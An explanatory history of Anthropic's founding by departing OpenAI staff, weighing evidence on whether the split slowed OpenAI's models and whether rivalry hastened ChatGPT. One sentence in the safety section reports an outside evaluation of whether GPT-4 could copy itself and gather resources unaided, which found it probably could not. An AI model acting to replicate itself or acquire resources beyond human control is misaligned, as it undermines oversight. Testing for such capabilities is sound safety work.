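# The 2021 founding of Anthropic by OpenAI staff and its effect on OpenAI's progress

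## Who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned with a group of colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. The group included several of the people who had built OpenAI's best model at the time.

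OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so people cite the split when they argue about how much an AI lab depends on its key researchers. Those arguments tend to mix up OpenAI's own speed, its lead over rivals and the speed of the whole field, which can change separately. For example, if employees leave and start a strong competitor, their old employer may work as fast as before and still lose its lead.

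### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI launched in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its main funder, Elon Musk, left in early 2018, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In May 2020 the lab introduced GPT-3. Soon afterward it began selling access through an API, which lets outside programmers send text to the model and get text back. In a statement of 29 December, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product.

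GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that this was ten times more than any earlier model of its type had. The paper also reports that GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its input, with no further training.

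The case for building something so large came from scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and measured the error of each. With enough data, the error L depended on the number of parameters N as

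L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the error by about 0.95. For compute the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. These are small gains, but they held with great regularity over many orders of magnitude, and a lab that knows the curve can estimate from cheap runs what an expensive one will deliver. GPT-3 was an expensive one. It took several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute (one is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations), against tens for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

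OpenAI was also researching how to make such models behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained further to give answers that the second one scores highly. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer.

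### The people who left

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016. He set its research direction jointly with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and he designed and led the GPT-3 research. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* also credits him with a large part in scaling up the GPT models. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale. The essay pushed OpenAI's research toward large language models, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Chinese journalist 龙's report on Kevin Roose's September 2026 article in The Atlantic.

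His sister Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy. She had earlier led the language project with Alec Radford, the researcher whose work started the GPT series. Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Ben Mann had built much of the training system. Jared Kaplan, a Johns Hopkins physicist who also worked at OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish had led the scaling-laws research. Chris Olah was a pioneer of interpretability, and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, was policy director. Among the other early staff, Amanda Askell had worked on the human evaluations of GPT-3 and Tom Henighan on scaling experiments. Catherine Olsson was a software engineer, and Nicholas Joseph and Kamal Ndousse were technical staff.

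Published counts of this group differ because they cover different sets of people. OpenAI's statement mentioned Amodei and "a handful" of unnamed colleagues who were planning a new project. Roose counts seven people, including Amodei, who resigned together at an online staff meeting that December. Neuron Makers names them as the two Amodeis, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Olah and Clark. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished, give the total departures some weeks later as the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees".

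The fourth number, eleven, comes from press coverage in June 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) listed the former OpenAI staff then publicly known to be at Anthropic, most of whom had left OpenAI between December and January. The list omits Kaplan and Olah. Adding them makes thirteen, the siblings and eleven others, which fits Hagey and Jin's figure.

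Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop RLHF, left OpenAI at about the same time but founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, instead of joining Anthropic. His departure also counts among OpenAI's losses that winter.

### How much of the GPT-3 team went

Author lists give a rough measure of OpenAI's loss. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) lists 22 Anthropic researchers. Eight of them (Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann and McCandlish) are also among the 31 authors listed on the GPT-3 paper, and five (Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan and McCandlish) are among the ten listed on the scaling-laws paper.

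The GPT-3 paper's authors contributed very unequally, so simply counting those who left is a poor measure of what OpenAI lost. Brown and colleagues list each person's contributions at the end of the paper, and comparing that list with who later moved to Anthropic shows which parts of the work lost people.

| Work on GPT-3 | People credited | At Anthropic by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the gains from scale | 2 | 2 (Kaplan, McCandlish) |
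| Pre-training experiments | 4 | 3 (Amodei, Brown, Mann) |
| Test tasks and the software for them | 8 | 6 (Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann, McCandlish) |
| Large models and training infrastructure | 7 | 3 (Amodei, Brown, Mann) |
| Writing the paper | 10 | 6 (Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish) |
| Optimising the computing clusters | 6 | 0 |

By this measure OpenAI lost most of the people who planned and ran the main experiments, and none of the six who made the hardware run efficiently. Several central authors stayed. Radford had first shown that language models can learn from a few examples, and Sutskever had argued early for scaling. Nick Ryder was the fourth person on the pre-training experiments. Prafulla Dhariwal had written an early version of the code, Scott Gray had written the fast low-level routines for the chips, and Jeffrey Wu and Mark Chen had both worked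 on splitting the model across many machines. (The other 23 authors did not all stay, of course. Some went elsewhere.)

Both lists also omit Olah and Daniela Amodei, so they don't show what OpenAI lost in interpretability and management. Kaplan and McCandlish had already published their main result, the scaling curves, in January 2020. OpenAI could still use those curves after they left, but it lost their judgment about what to try next.

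### Competing explanations

OpenAI gave the earliest and friendliest explanation in its statement, which said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship", and Amodei had thanked him in front of the staff. This goodwill is not strong evidence, because the two sides had by then agreed not to disparage each other in public.

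The 2026 accounts are much less friendly. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. According to the second Chinese report of Roose's article, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chats. When most of the witnesses spoke, the events were several years old and the two companies had become bitter rivals.

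Both accounts begin with safety and commerce. In 2017, as Musk withdrew, OpenAI needed money. Roose reports that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who later became president, devised a "Countries Plan" under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Hagey and Jin attribute the idea to Brockman, who proposed the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council as buyers. Amodei thought it close to treason and considered quitting. In a December 2017 email, he warned that the plan would intensify an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international cooperative project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Five people described the plan to Roose, so the denial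 may depend on how far a proposal must get before a company has "considered" it.

Quarrels over GPT-3 followed. Amodei worried about misuse and asked Altman for the list of customers with early access. He received a list and later found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. In 2020 Altman also proposed giving the rapper Kanye West early access, but Clark blocked it.

The dispute over the Microsoft deal was more serious. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, another project that came closer to safe AGI. Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not block this, for instance by vetoing a sale of OpenAI to the other project. The two reports of Roose's article differ on what happened next. In 龙's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term, and Amodei believed Altman had either given way or never raised it, and had then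 lied. In 量子位's version, Altman promised to take care of the term but failed to get it into the contract. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

By this point a disagreement about policy had become one about Altman's honesty, and Hagey and Jin report earlier reasons to doubt it. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two that they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Some time after November 2019, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and named another executive as the source. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman denied having said it. Amodei has since described distrust as a central reason for leaving. In a Bloomberg interview reported in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei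 says he left OpenAI*, he asked why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

There were also disputes over power and credit, many of them between Amodei and Brockman. Brockman wanted to join the language-model research, but the Amodeis refused, and Daniela offered to step down as its head if he joined. He stayed off the project, though he worked on OpenAI's main models after the split. Amodei felt that Altman played down his role. In 2018 he was angry that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, having contributed less to it than Amodei had. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research, a November 2019 email to the board promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed "not to denigrate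 projects he doesn't believe in". In March 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucracy. Altman had read it beforehand and called it "tough but fair".

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* says Hagey's reporting amply supports the safety explanation, but that personal slights and power struggles also played a part. That seems right, but it understates how tangled the motives were. Amodei's conditions for staying show this best. Roose reports that he wanted the safety team to have the power to stop product launches. Hagey and Jin report that he insisted on answering directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. A veto over launches is a safety measure, but it would also have transferred a lot of authority to the man who led the safety team, which is how some at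 OpenAI saw it. Former colleagues told Roose that Amodei used to present his own position as the morally right one, which made any opponent look careless about safety. From Amodei's side, if management could override any safeguard that cost money, only formal power would protect it.

There is no good way to tell which motive came first, but rivalry alone doesn't fit the dates well. Amodei was objecting on principle by 2017, and in 2019 he wrote to colleagues that commercial pressure might make OpenAI's progress on safety temporary. He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI lab, until Kaplan suggested that they start their own company. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that contrasted "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25%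 market.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the Amodeis. The reasons Brown, McCandlish and Henighan left are much less clear. They may have shared all of Dario's complaints, or they may mostly have wanted to keep working with the same people.

### The exit terms and the first money

By late 2020 seven people were planning their exit in a private chat channel called "BATNA", business-school shorthand for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Once it was clear Altman would not meet Amodei's conditions, they hired lawyers. Daniela led the talks, which the group called "the Divorce". Roose reports four main terms, which bear on OpenAI's loss in quite different ways.

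The departing group got a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff. They had already discussed which researchers to take, so OpenAI's losses grew immediately. This recruitment probably accounts for much of the group's growth from seven people to about thirteen. In exchange, Anthropic promised not to poach from OpenAI for the following year. That gave OpenAI most of 2021 to rebuild its teams without the people who knew them best recruiting from them. As 量子位 describes the promise, however, it covered only active recruitment, so an OpenAI researcher would still have been free to apply unprompted.

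The departing employees could also take some internal research documents with them. OpenAI kept its own copies, so this did not slow its work, but it could have saved Anthropic months of rediscovery and so shortened OpenAI's lead. The last term, a mutual promise of non-disparagement, made it harder for the founders to persuade OpenAI's remaining staff or its customers that OpenAI was unsafe. It also kept the reasons for the split out of public view, which is one cause of the conflicting stories today.

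Moments after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI removed all seven from the video call, cancelled their email and chat accounts and locked their laptops remotely. Colleagues were still asking in the meeting's chat who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager was. Such a cut-off protects secrets but rules out an orderly handover afterward. Management had known for some time, though, that the departure was coming. Before the year ended, OpenAI made Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, senior vice president of research, product and partnerships.

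Anthropic started without computers, data or a name. The founders wanted to call it "Sparrow Systems", after a fable about sparrows who look for an owl to help them before working out how to control it, but somebody already owned the web address. Amodei initially planned a safety lab of about 50 people, and he estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. In May 2021 the company announced its first funding round, of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The round was about an eighth of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI in 2019, and little more than 1% of Amodei's estimate for AGI. AI Business quoted Amodei as saying that the company expected to concentrate on research for the time being. Anthropic built a chatbot in 2022 but held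 off releasing it.

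## Did OpenAI's progress slow after they left?

OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, with the future Anthropic founders on staff, and 34 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, mostly without them. Most of the extra time probably had causes other than their departure. GPT-4 took roughly 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, OpenAI had to help design a new supercomputer for it, and then the company tested the finished model for about seven months. The split may still have delayed OpenAI's main models by a few months, and the available figures are too coarse to rule that out. It much more clearly hurt OpenAI's interpretability research.

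### The release record

| Date | Release or milestone |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters |
| December 2020 | Amodei's group resigns |
| January 2021 | DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions |
| July 2021 | Codex, a GPT model with further training on computer code |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better after RLHF |
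| About March 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 |

Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a lab works, because a lab can hold back a finished model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but kept its largest version back until that November, out of concern about misuse. It also held on to GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, gives August 2022 as the end of training, only 27 months after GPT-3 came out. (That figure slightly flatters OpenAI. GPT-3 must also have finished training some time before its release, so the gap between the two training runs was a bit longer than 27 months.)

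The clearest sign of a slowdown in this record is that, for almost two years after GPT-3, OpenAI trained no larger general language model that the public knows of. GPT-3.5 did not come until early 2022.

The people who had left also contributed a lot to some of the 2021 releases. The Codex paper lists Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Nicholas Joseph among its authors, and DALL-E appeared only weeks after the resignations. InstructGPT, DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 are better evidence of what OpenAI could do without them.

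### Growth in training compute

A longer interval between models matters less if the increase in compute was also larger, so it helps to compare growth in compute per year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations to train and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. A reasonable figure for GPT-2 is 4 × 10^21, or 46 petaflop/s-days, which fits the "tens" that Brown and colleagues reported. If compute grows by a factor of R over m months, it grows by a factor of R^(12/m) per year.

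| | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to end of GPT-4's training | GPT-3 to GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 15 months | 27 months | 34 months |
| Total growth in compute | 75× | 67× | 67× |
| Growth per year | 32× | 6.5× | 4.4× |

The two steps were about the same size, but the second took much longer, so yearly growth fell by a factor of five to seven. Uncertainty about GPT-2's training compute has little effect on this result. Even if training GPT-2 took 100 petaflop/s-days, the first step still works out to about 17-fold growth a year.

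Compute growth of 32-fold a year could not last. Early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of their day, so labs could scale them up quickly on existing hardware. Epoch AI finds that growth in compute for the ten largest language models slowed around mid-2020, when they caught up with the rest of the field, and has since been about fivefold a year. The date of the slowdown is uncertain (the 90% interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021), but the best estimate is half a year before the split.

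If OpenAI had kept to its old 15-month interval between models, GPT-4 would have come out in August 2021, but no lab was close to training such a model that year. Gopher, a language model that DeepMind introduced that December, used 5.76 × 10^23 operations in training, about a thirty-fifth of GPT-4's total.

A fairer baseline is the industry's usual growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At fourfold growth, a 67-fold increase takes 36 months, and at fivefold it takes 31. OpenAI took 34 months, so it was on schedule by this measure, though the comparison would miss a short delay. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* marks its GPT-4 estimate as low-precision, and an error of a factor of two would shift the expected date by five or six months. OpenAI was also a large part of the industry, so a slowdown there would have lowered the baseline itself.

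### How OpenAI lost and regained its lead

Rivals did catch up in this period, with three models that surpassed GPT-3. DeepMind introduced Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021 and a better model, Chinchilla, in March 2022. Google followed with PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022.

Chinchilla is the most interesting of them here, because it came from finding a mistake in the scaling laws that Kaplan and McCandlish had worked out at OpenAI. Those laws said how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The compute C for a language model is roughly

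C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had concluded that with ten times the compute, a lab should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They found that both quantities should grow about equally, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

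Much of the error came from the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the model at each step. Labs normally lower the rate during a run, and a model does best if it has come down by the time training ends. The OpenAI team used one schedule for all its models, whatever the length of training. It then used results from partway through long runs to estimate the results of shorter ones, but these were worse than a short run with its own schedule would have produced. This made small amounts of text look less useful than they were, so the best amount seemed to start high and grow slowly with the computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that many of the OpenAI team's models had under 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

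According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the corrected rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest error for a given training budget. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so GPT-3's budget would have suited a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, rather than the 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens OpenAI used. Chinchilla followed the new rule, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests using the same compute.

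Nobody knows whether the split is why DeepMind found the error first. Two of the people best placed to find it had left OpenAI, but they had also made the error, and they might not have gone back to it if they had stayed. Trevor Cai and Jack Rae, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, later brought some of DeepMind's expertise to OpenAI, where both worked on GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or the amount of text used to train it, so it is unclear how closely the company followed the corrected rule.

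By 2022, OpenAI's lead in language models had mostly gone. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 70.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while PaLM scored 69.3% and Chinchilla 67.0%. The report also compares GPT-3.5 with the best outside language model on each of seven tests. GPT-3.5 was ahead on two, tied on one and behind on four. That comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-3.5, because some of the outside models were newer.

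GPT-4 put OpenAI back in the lead. It scored 85.5% on the same version of MMLU and beat every language model from outside OpenAI on all seven tests. On six of them, it also beat systems specially tuned for that test. It scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Google may have had better models that it hadn't published, but GPT-4 led the published ones by a wide margin.

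None of this evidence measures OpenAI's own speed very well. Google and DeepMind could have caught up by moving faster while OpenAI kept its pace. OpenAI's quiet 2021 would also look the same from outside whether the company had slowed down or was preparing a bigger jump, and GPT-4 suggests that it spent a good part of the year preparing one.

### Other reasons for the long gap

The biggest factor was probably hardware. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that over the previous two years it had rebuilt all of its software for training models and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Data Center Dynamics' *As OpenAI releases GPT-4, Microsoft details Azure AI infrastructure behind it* reports that Microsoft deployed tens of thousands of Nvidia chips on a fast network. OpenAI used GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system, found and fixed some bugs, and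 then trained GPT-4.

OpenAI began rebuilding its training software in early 2021, just after Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who had built much of the old system, had left. Perhaps it did so partly because the people who understood the old system best were gone. OpenAI says it needed a system that behaved predictably at every scale because a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error. That is enough to explain the rebuild, but both reasons could be true.

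Larger models also take longer to train. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* notes a trend toward longer runs and assumes that future ones will last two to nine months. Longer training can explain only a few months of the gap.

Safety testing explains more of the 34-month gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and more than 50 eventually took part. The company also spent six months training the model to be more accurate and to refuse harmful requests. The months from August to the release in March 2023 were about a fifth of the gap, and they have little to do with how fast OpenAI could build a model.

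Products also took up staff and computers. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI ran a growing API business and released Codex, InstructGPT, DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT. Some of this work helped GPT-4, however. For example, OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts. Amodei's group had wanted less emphasis on products, so their departure may have made the shift toward products easier, but OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 before they left.

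### Who took over

OpenAI replaced the leaders who left mostly with people it already had. Ilya Sutskever stayed on as chief scientist, and Mira Murati took charge of research, product and partnerships. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, promoted Murati to chief technology officer after she had done that job for 18 months. He also made Greg Brockman president and said Brockman was "currently focused on training our flagship AI systems". The Amodeis had kept Brockman off the language project, so the split added an experienced engineer to the work on OpenAI's main models.

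The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and 18 of them appear in the contributor list of the GPT-4 report, published almost three years later. Eight of the other 13 had gone to Anthropic, so more than three quarters of the 23 who did not join Anthropic were still contributing. One of the remaining five, Melanie Subbiah, tested GPT-4 as an outside expert. The list isn't a staff register, so a missing name doesn't prove that someone had left. The 18 include all six people who had made the computing clusters run efficiently for GPT-3. One of the six, Christopher Berner, led the supercomputing work for GPT-4.

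The leaders of the main training run were mostly new to the job, though. OpenAI names 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Only Berner, Christopher Hesse and Nick Ryder had been authors on GPT-3. The overall lead, Jakub Pachocki, was not a GPT-3 author. The 2021 Codex paper lists 11 of the 18 as authors, so most of this team was probably at OpenAI within months of the split. OpenAI had enough strong engineers to replace those who left, and many of them had a year or more to practise on smaller projects before GPT-4.

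OpenAI also recovered the skill that it seemed most likely to have lost. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted the gains from scale for GPT-3, and both had left. Yet shortly after GPT-4's training began, the new team predicted its final error accurately from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where c is the error that would remain however much compute they used. The formula comes from a 2020 paper led by Tom Henighan, who had also gone to Anthropic. Several of Henighan's co-authors were still at OpenAI, and the method was public anyway.

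Bob McGrew, who later became OpenAI's chief research officer, described this period in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*OpenAI’s former Head of Research, Bob McGrew*, 2025). He recalled that OpenAI's plan was already "fairly obvious internally" when it had just trained GPT-3. The plan was to scale up pre-training to reach GPT-4 and to add images and other kinds of data, so that a model could eventually use a computer. Two people had worked on computer use together before the split. One went to Anthropic, and the other stayed and later developed Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent.

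McGrew also says that in 2021, "after the Anthropic people left", OpenAI began seriously developing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A lab in disarray would have struggled to start a major new line of research.

McGrew doesn't mention any time lost to the split. As a former OpenAI leader, he has some reason to remember the period as smooth, and nobody asked him about delays. But his account fits the other evidence. If everyone there knew what to do next, OpenAI mainly needed chips and engineers, and it had kept most of its engineers. McGrew also says that a lab can't really pre-train its next big model until it has a new data center, which takes years.

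### Safety and interpretability

The loss looked worse in safety research. Paul Christiano had left as well as Amodei's group, and in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from that winter, one commenter wondered what research OpenAI had left on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Another replied that Jan Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. Leike came from DeepMind and, with Christiano, Amodei and Brown, had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that underlies RLHF.

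Under Leike this work recovered quickly. OpenAI released InstructGPT about a year after the split, and the same methods went into ChatGPT and GPT-4. One reason is that the main alignment team had survived better than outsiders assumed. Jacob Hilton wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that of its seven members at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in 2022 and none were at Anthropic. That count is accurate, but it leaves out the interpretability team and Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had managed much of the safety work. Christiano was soon helping OpenAI from outside. His Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not.

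Interpretability research did not recover in the same way. At OpenAI, Chris Olah's team had been tracing how individual neurons in image-recognition networks combine to detect features such as curves and dog heads. The team's last major OpenAI paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, came out in March 2021, after Olah had left. It described neurons that respond to an idea, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and written words. OpenAI's next major interpretability paper, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, came out 26 months later, in May 2023.

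Olah's departure only partly explains that gap. Gabriel Goh, Chelsea Voss and Michael Petrov, who helped write the 2021 paper, were still at OpenAI and could presumably have continued the work. By the time of GPT-4, Goh had a leading role in handling long inputs, Voss in running evaluations and Petrov in checking hardware. The GPT-4 contributor list has no heading for interpretability. So OpenAI lost the head of the field's best-known team and then put some of the remaining experts on its next product. This probably didn't delay GPT-4 and may have helped it slightly, since training a bigger model didn't require understanding its neurons.

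## Did competition from Anthropic speed OpenAI up?

OpenAI probably launched ChatGPT a few weeks to a few months earlier because of Anthropic. Any effect on OpenAI's research is much harder to find. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT when it heard about Anthropic's chatbot.

Employees who leave can speed up their old firm in two ways. They know its plans and can build similar products, so if they start a rival, waiting becomes riskier for the old firm. The old firm may also lose the people who were arguing for delay. Both could apply to OpenAI. According to Karen Hao's book, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately, so OpenAI lost someone who had pushed for faster training as well as slower releases.

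### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

By the autumn of 2022 both companies could have released a chatbot. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 early in the year and finished training GPT-4 in August. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring.

Then OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman immediately ordered staff to fast-track a competing product (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, 2026). ChatGPT came out two weeks later, on 30 November.

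Hao gives a similar account, in which OpenAI's leaders heard a rumour that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot and decided to launch one based on GPT-3.5 instead of waiting for one based on GPT-4. The two accounts may rely on some of the same people, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and did not mention a rival. This doesn't contradict the other accounts, since OpenAI could have wanted both to get feedback and to be first. But wanting feedback doesn't explain why the launch had to happen within two weeks.

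Two weeks is far too short to train a large language model. The rush could affect the launch date, the interface and the amount of testing, but the underlying model was more than six months old. OpenAI already had the RLHF methods it had used for InstructGPT.

As a rough estimate, competition from Anthropic brought the launch of OpenAI's first chatbot forward by about three and a half months, assuming OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4. The true figure could be smaller, because OpenAI might have lost patience and released something sooner anyway, or larger, if ChatGPT's success encouraged OpenAI to hurry GPT-4 out.

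Reuters suggested that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without this rivalry. That seems right if the difference was a matter of months. Even a few months could matter a lot because of how other companies reacted. Hao reports that Google's leaders declared a "code red" after ChatGPT and merged the company's two main AI labs. Mark Zuckerberg turned Meta's full resources to generative AI, and Chinese companies and investors began seriously funding very large models. If ChatGPT had come out later, much of this spending would probably have started later too. The rush may therefore have sped up OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI itself.

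### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that in the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot, Claude, and that employees debated on its internal chat whether to release it. Some feared that a successful Claude would push other labs to rush out their own chatbots and cut back on testing. Amodei shared enough of this worry to keep Claude private.

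In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic explained that it had decided to use the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then a few partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had been testing Claude for months. Word may have spread through that testing, but none of the accounts describes how OpenAI found out.

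Amodei has stood by the decision, telling a Time reporter two years later, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." Singh also reports that, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the founders told investors there was one decision they were prepared to make again, and Singh appears to mean this one.

The company's current plans are less restrained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, because it thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. He also found that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Public shareholders are not forcing these plans on the seven founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form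 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and so could not be outvoted if they chose to hold back another model.

### Did Anthropic speed up the whole field?

Several critics think competition from Anthropic sped OpenAI up. In the Financial Times commentary *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) argues that the split between the two companies has led to something like a race toward ever more powerful models.

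Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic has accelerated the race in three ways. It has advanced the frontier itself. It has helped Chinese labs, which can train their models on Claude's answers (called distillation). And it has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

Zarkesh also describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh thinks the reasoning is self-reinforcing, because employees who believe that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and a reason to go on thinking badly of the rivals.

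Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and left around August 2026, so the letter is good evidence about the company's recent thinking but not about the ChatGPT episode. It contains no estimate of how much faster the field has moved. OpenAI would have faced strong pressure from Google even without Anthropic.

Some critics in the AI safety movement argue that Anthropic's founders set off the AI race while still at OpenAI, by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and publishing the scaling laws, and then made it worse by founding a competitor. The first half of this argument is about their work before the split. If that work sped OpenAI up, their departure should, if anything, have slowed it down.

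Critics who say competition from Anthropic sped OpenAI up point to Anthropic's products. In July 2023, Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024, Anthropic became the first lab to release an agent that could operate a computer, although it worked poorly. These were real but fairly modest competitive steps.

Anthropic's plans from early 2023 suggest that it was well behind OpenAI. That April, TechCrunch published details of a pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable as the best at the time. Anthropic expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months and to use about 10^25 operations of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training eight months earlier, is about twice that. Anthropic could have worried OpenAI into launching early, but it could hardly have been setting the pace in training.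 The charge that Anthropic itself pushes the frontier is much more plausible for 2025 and 2026.

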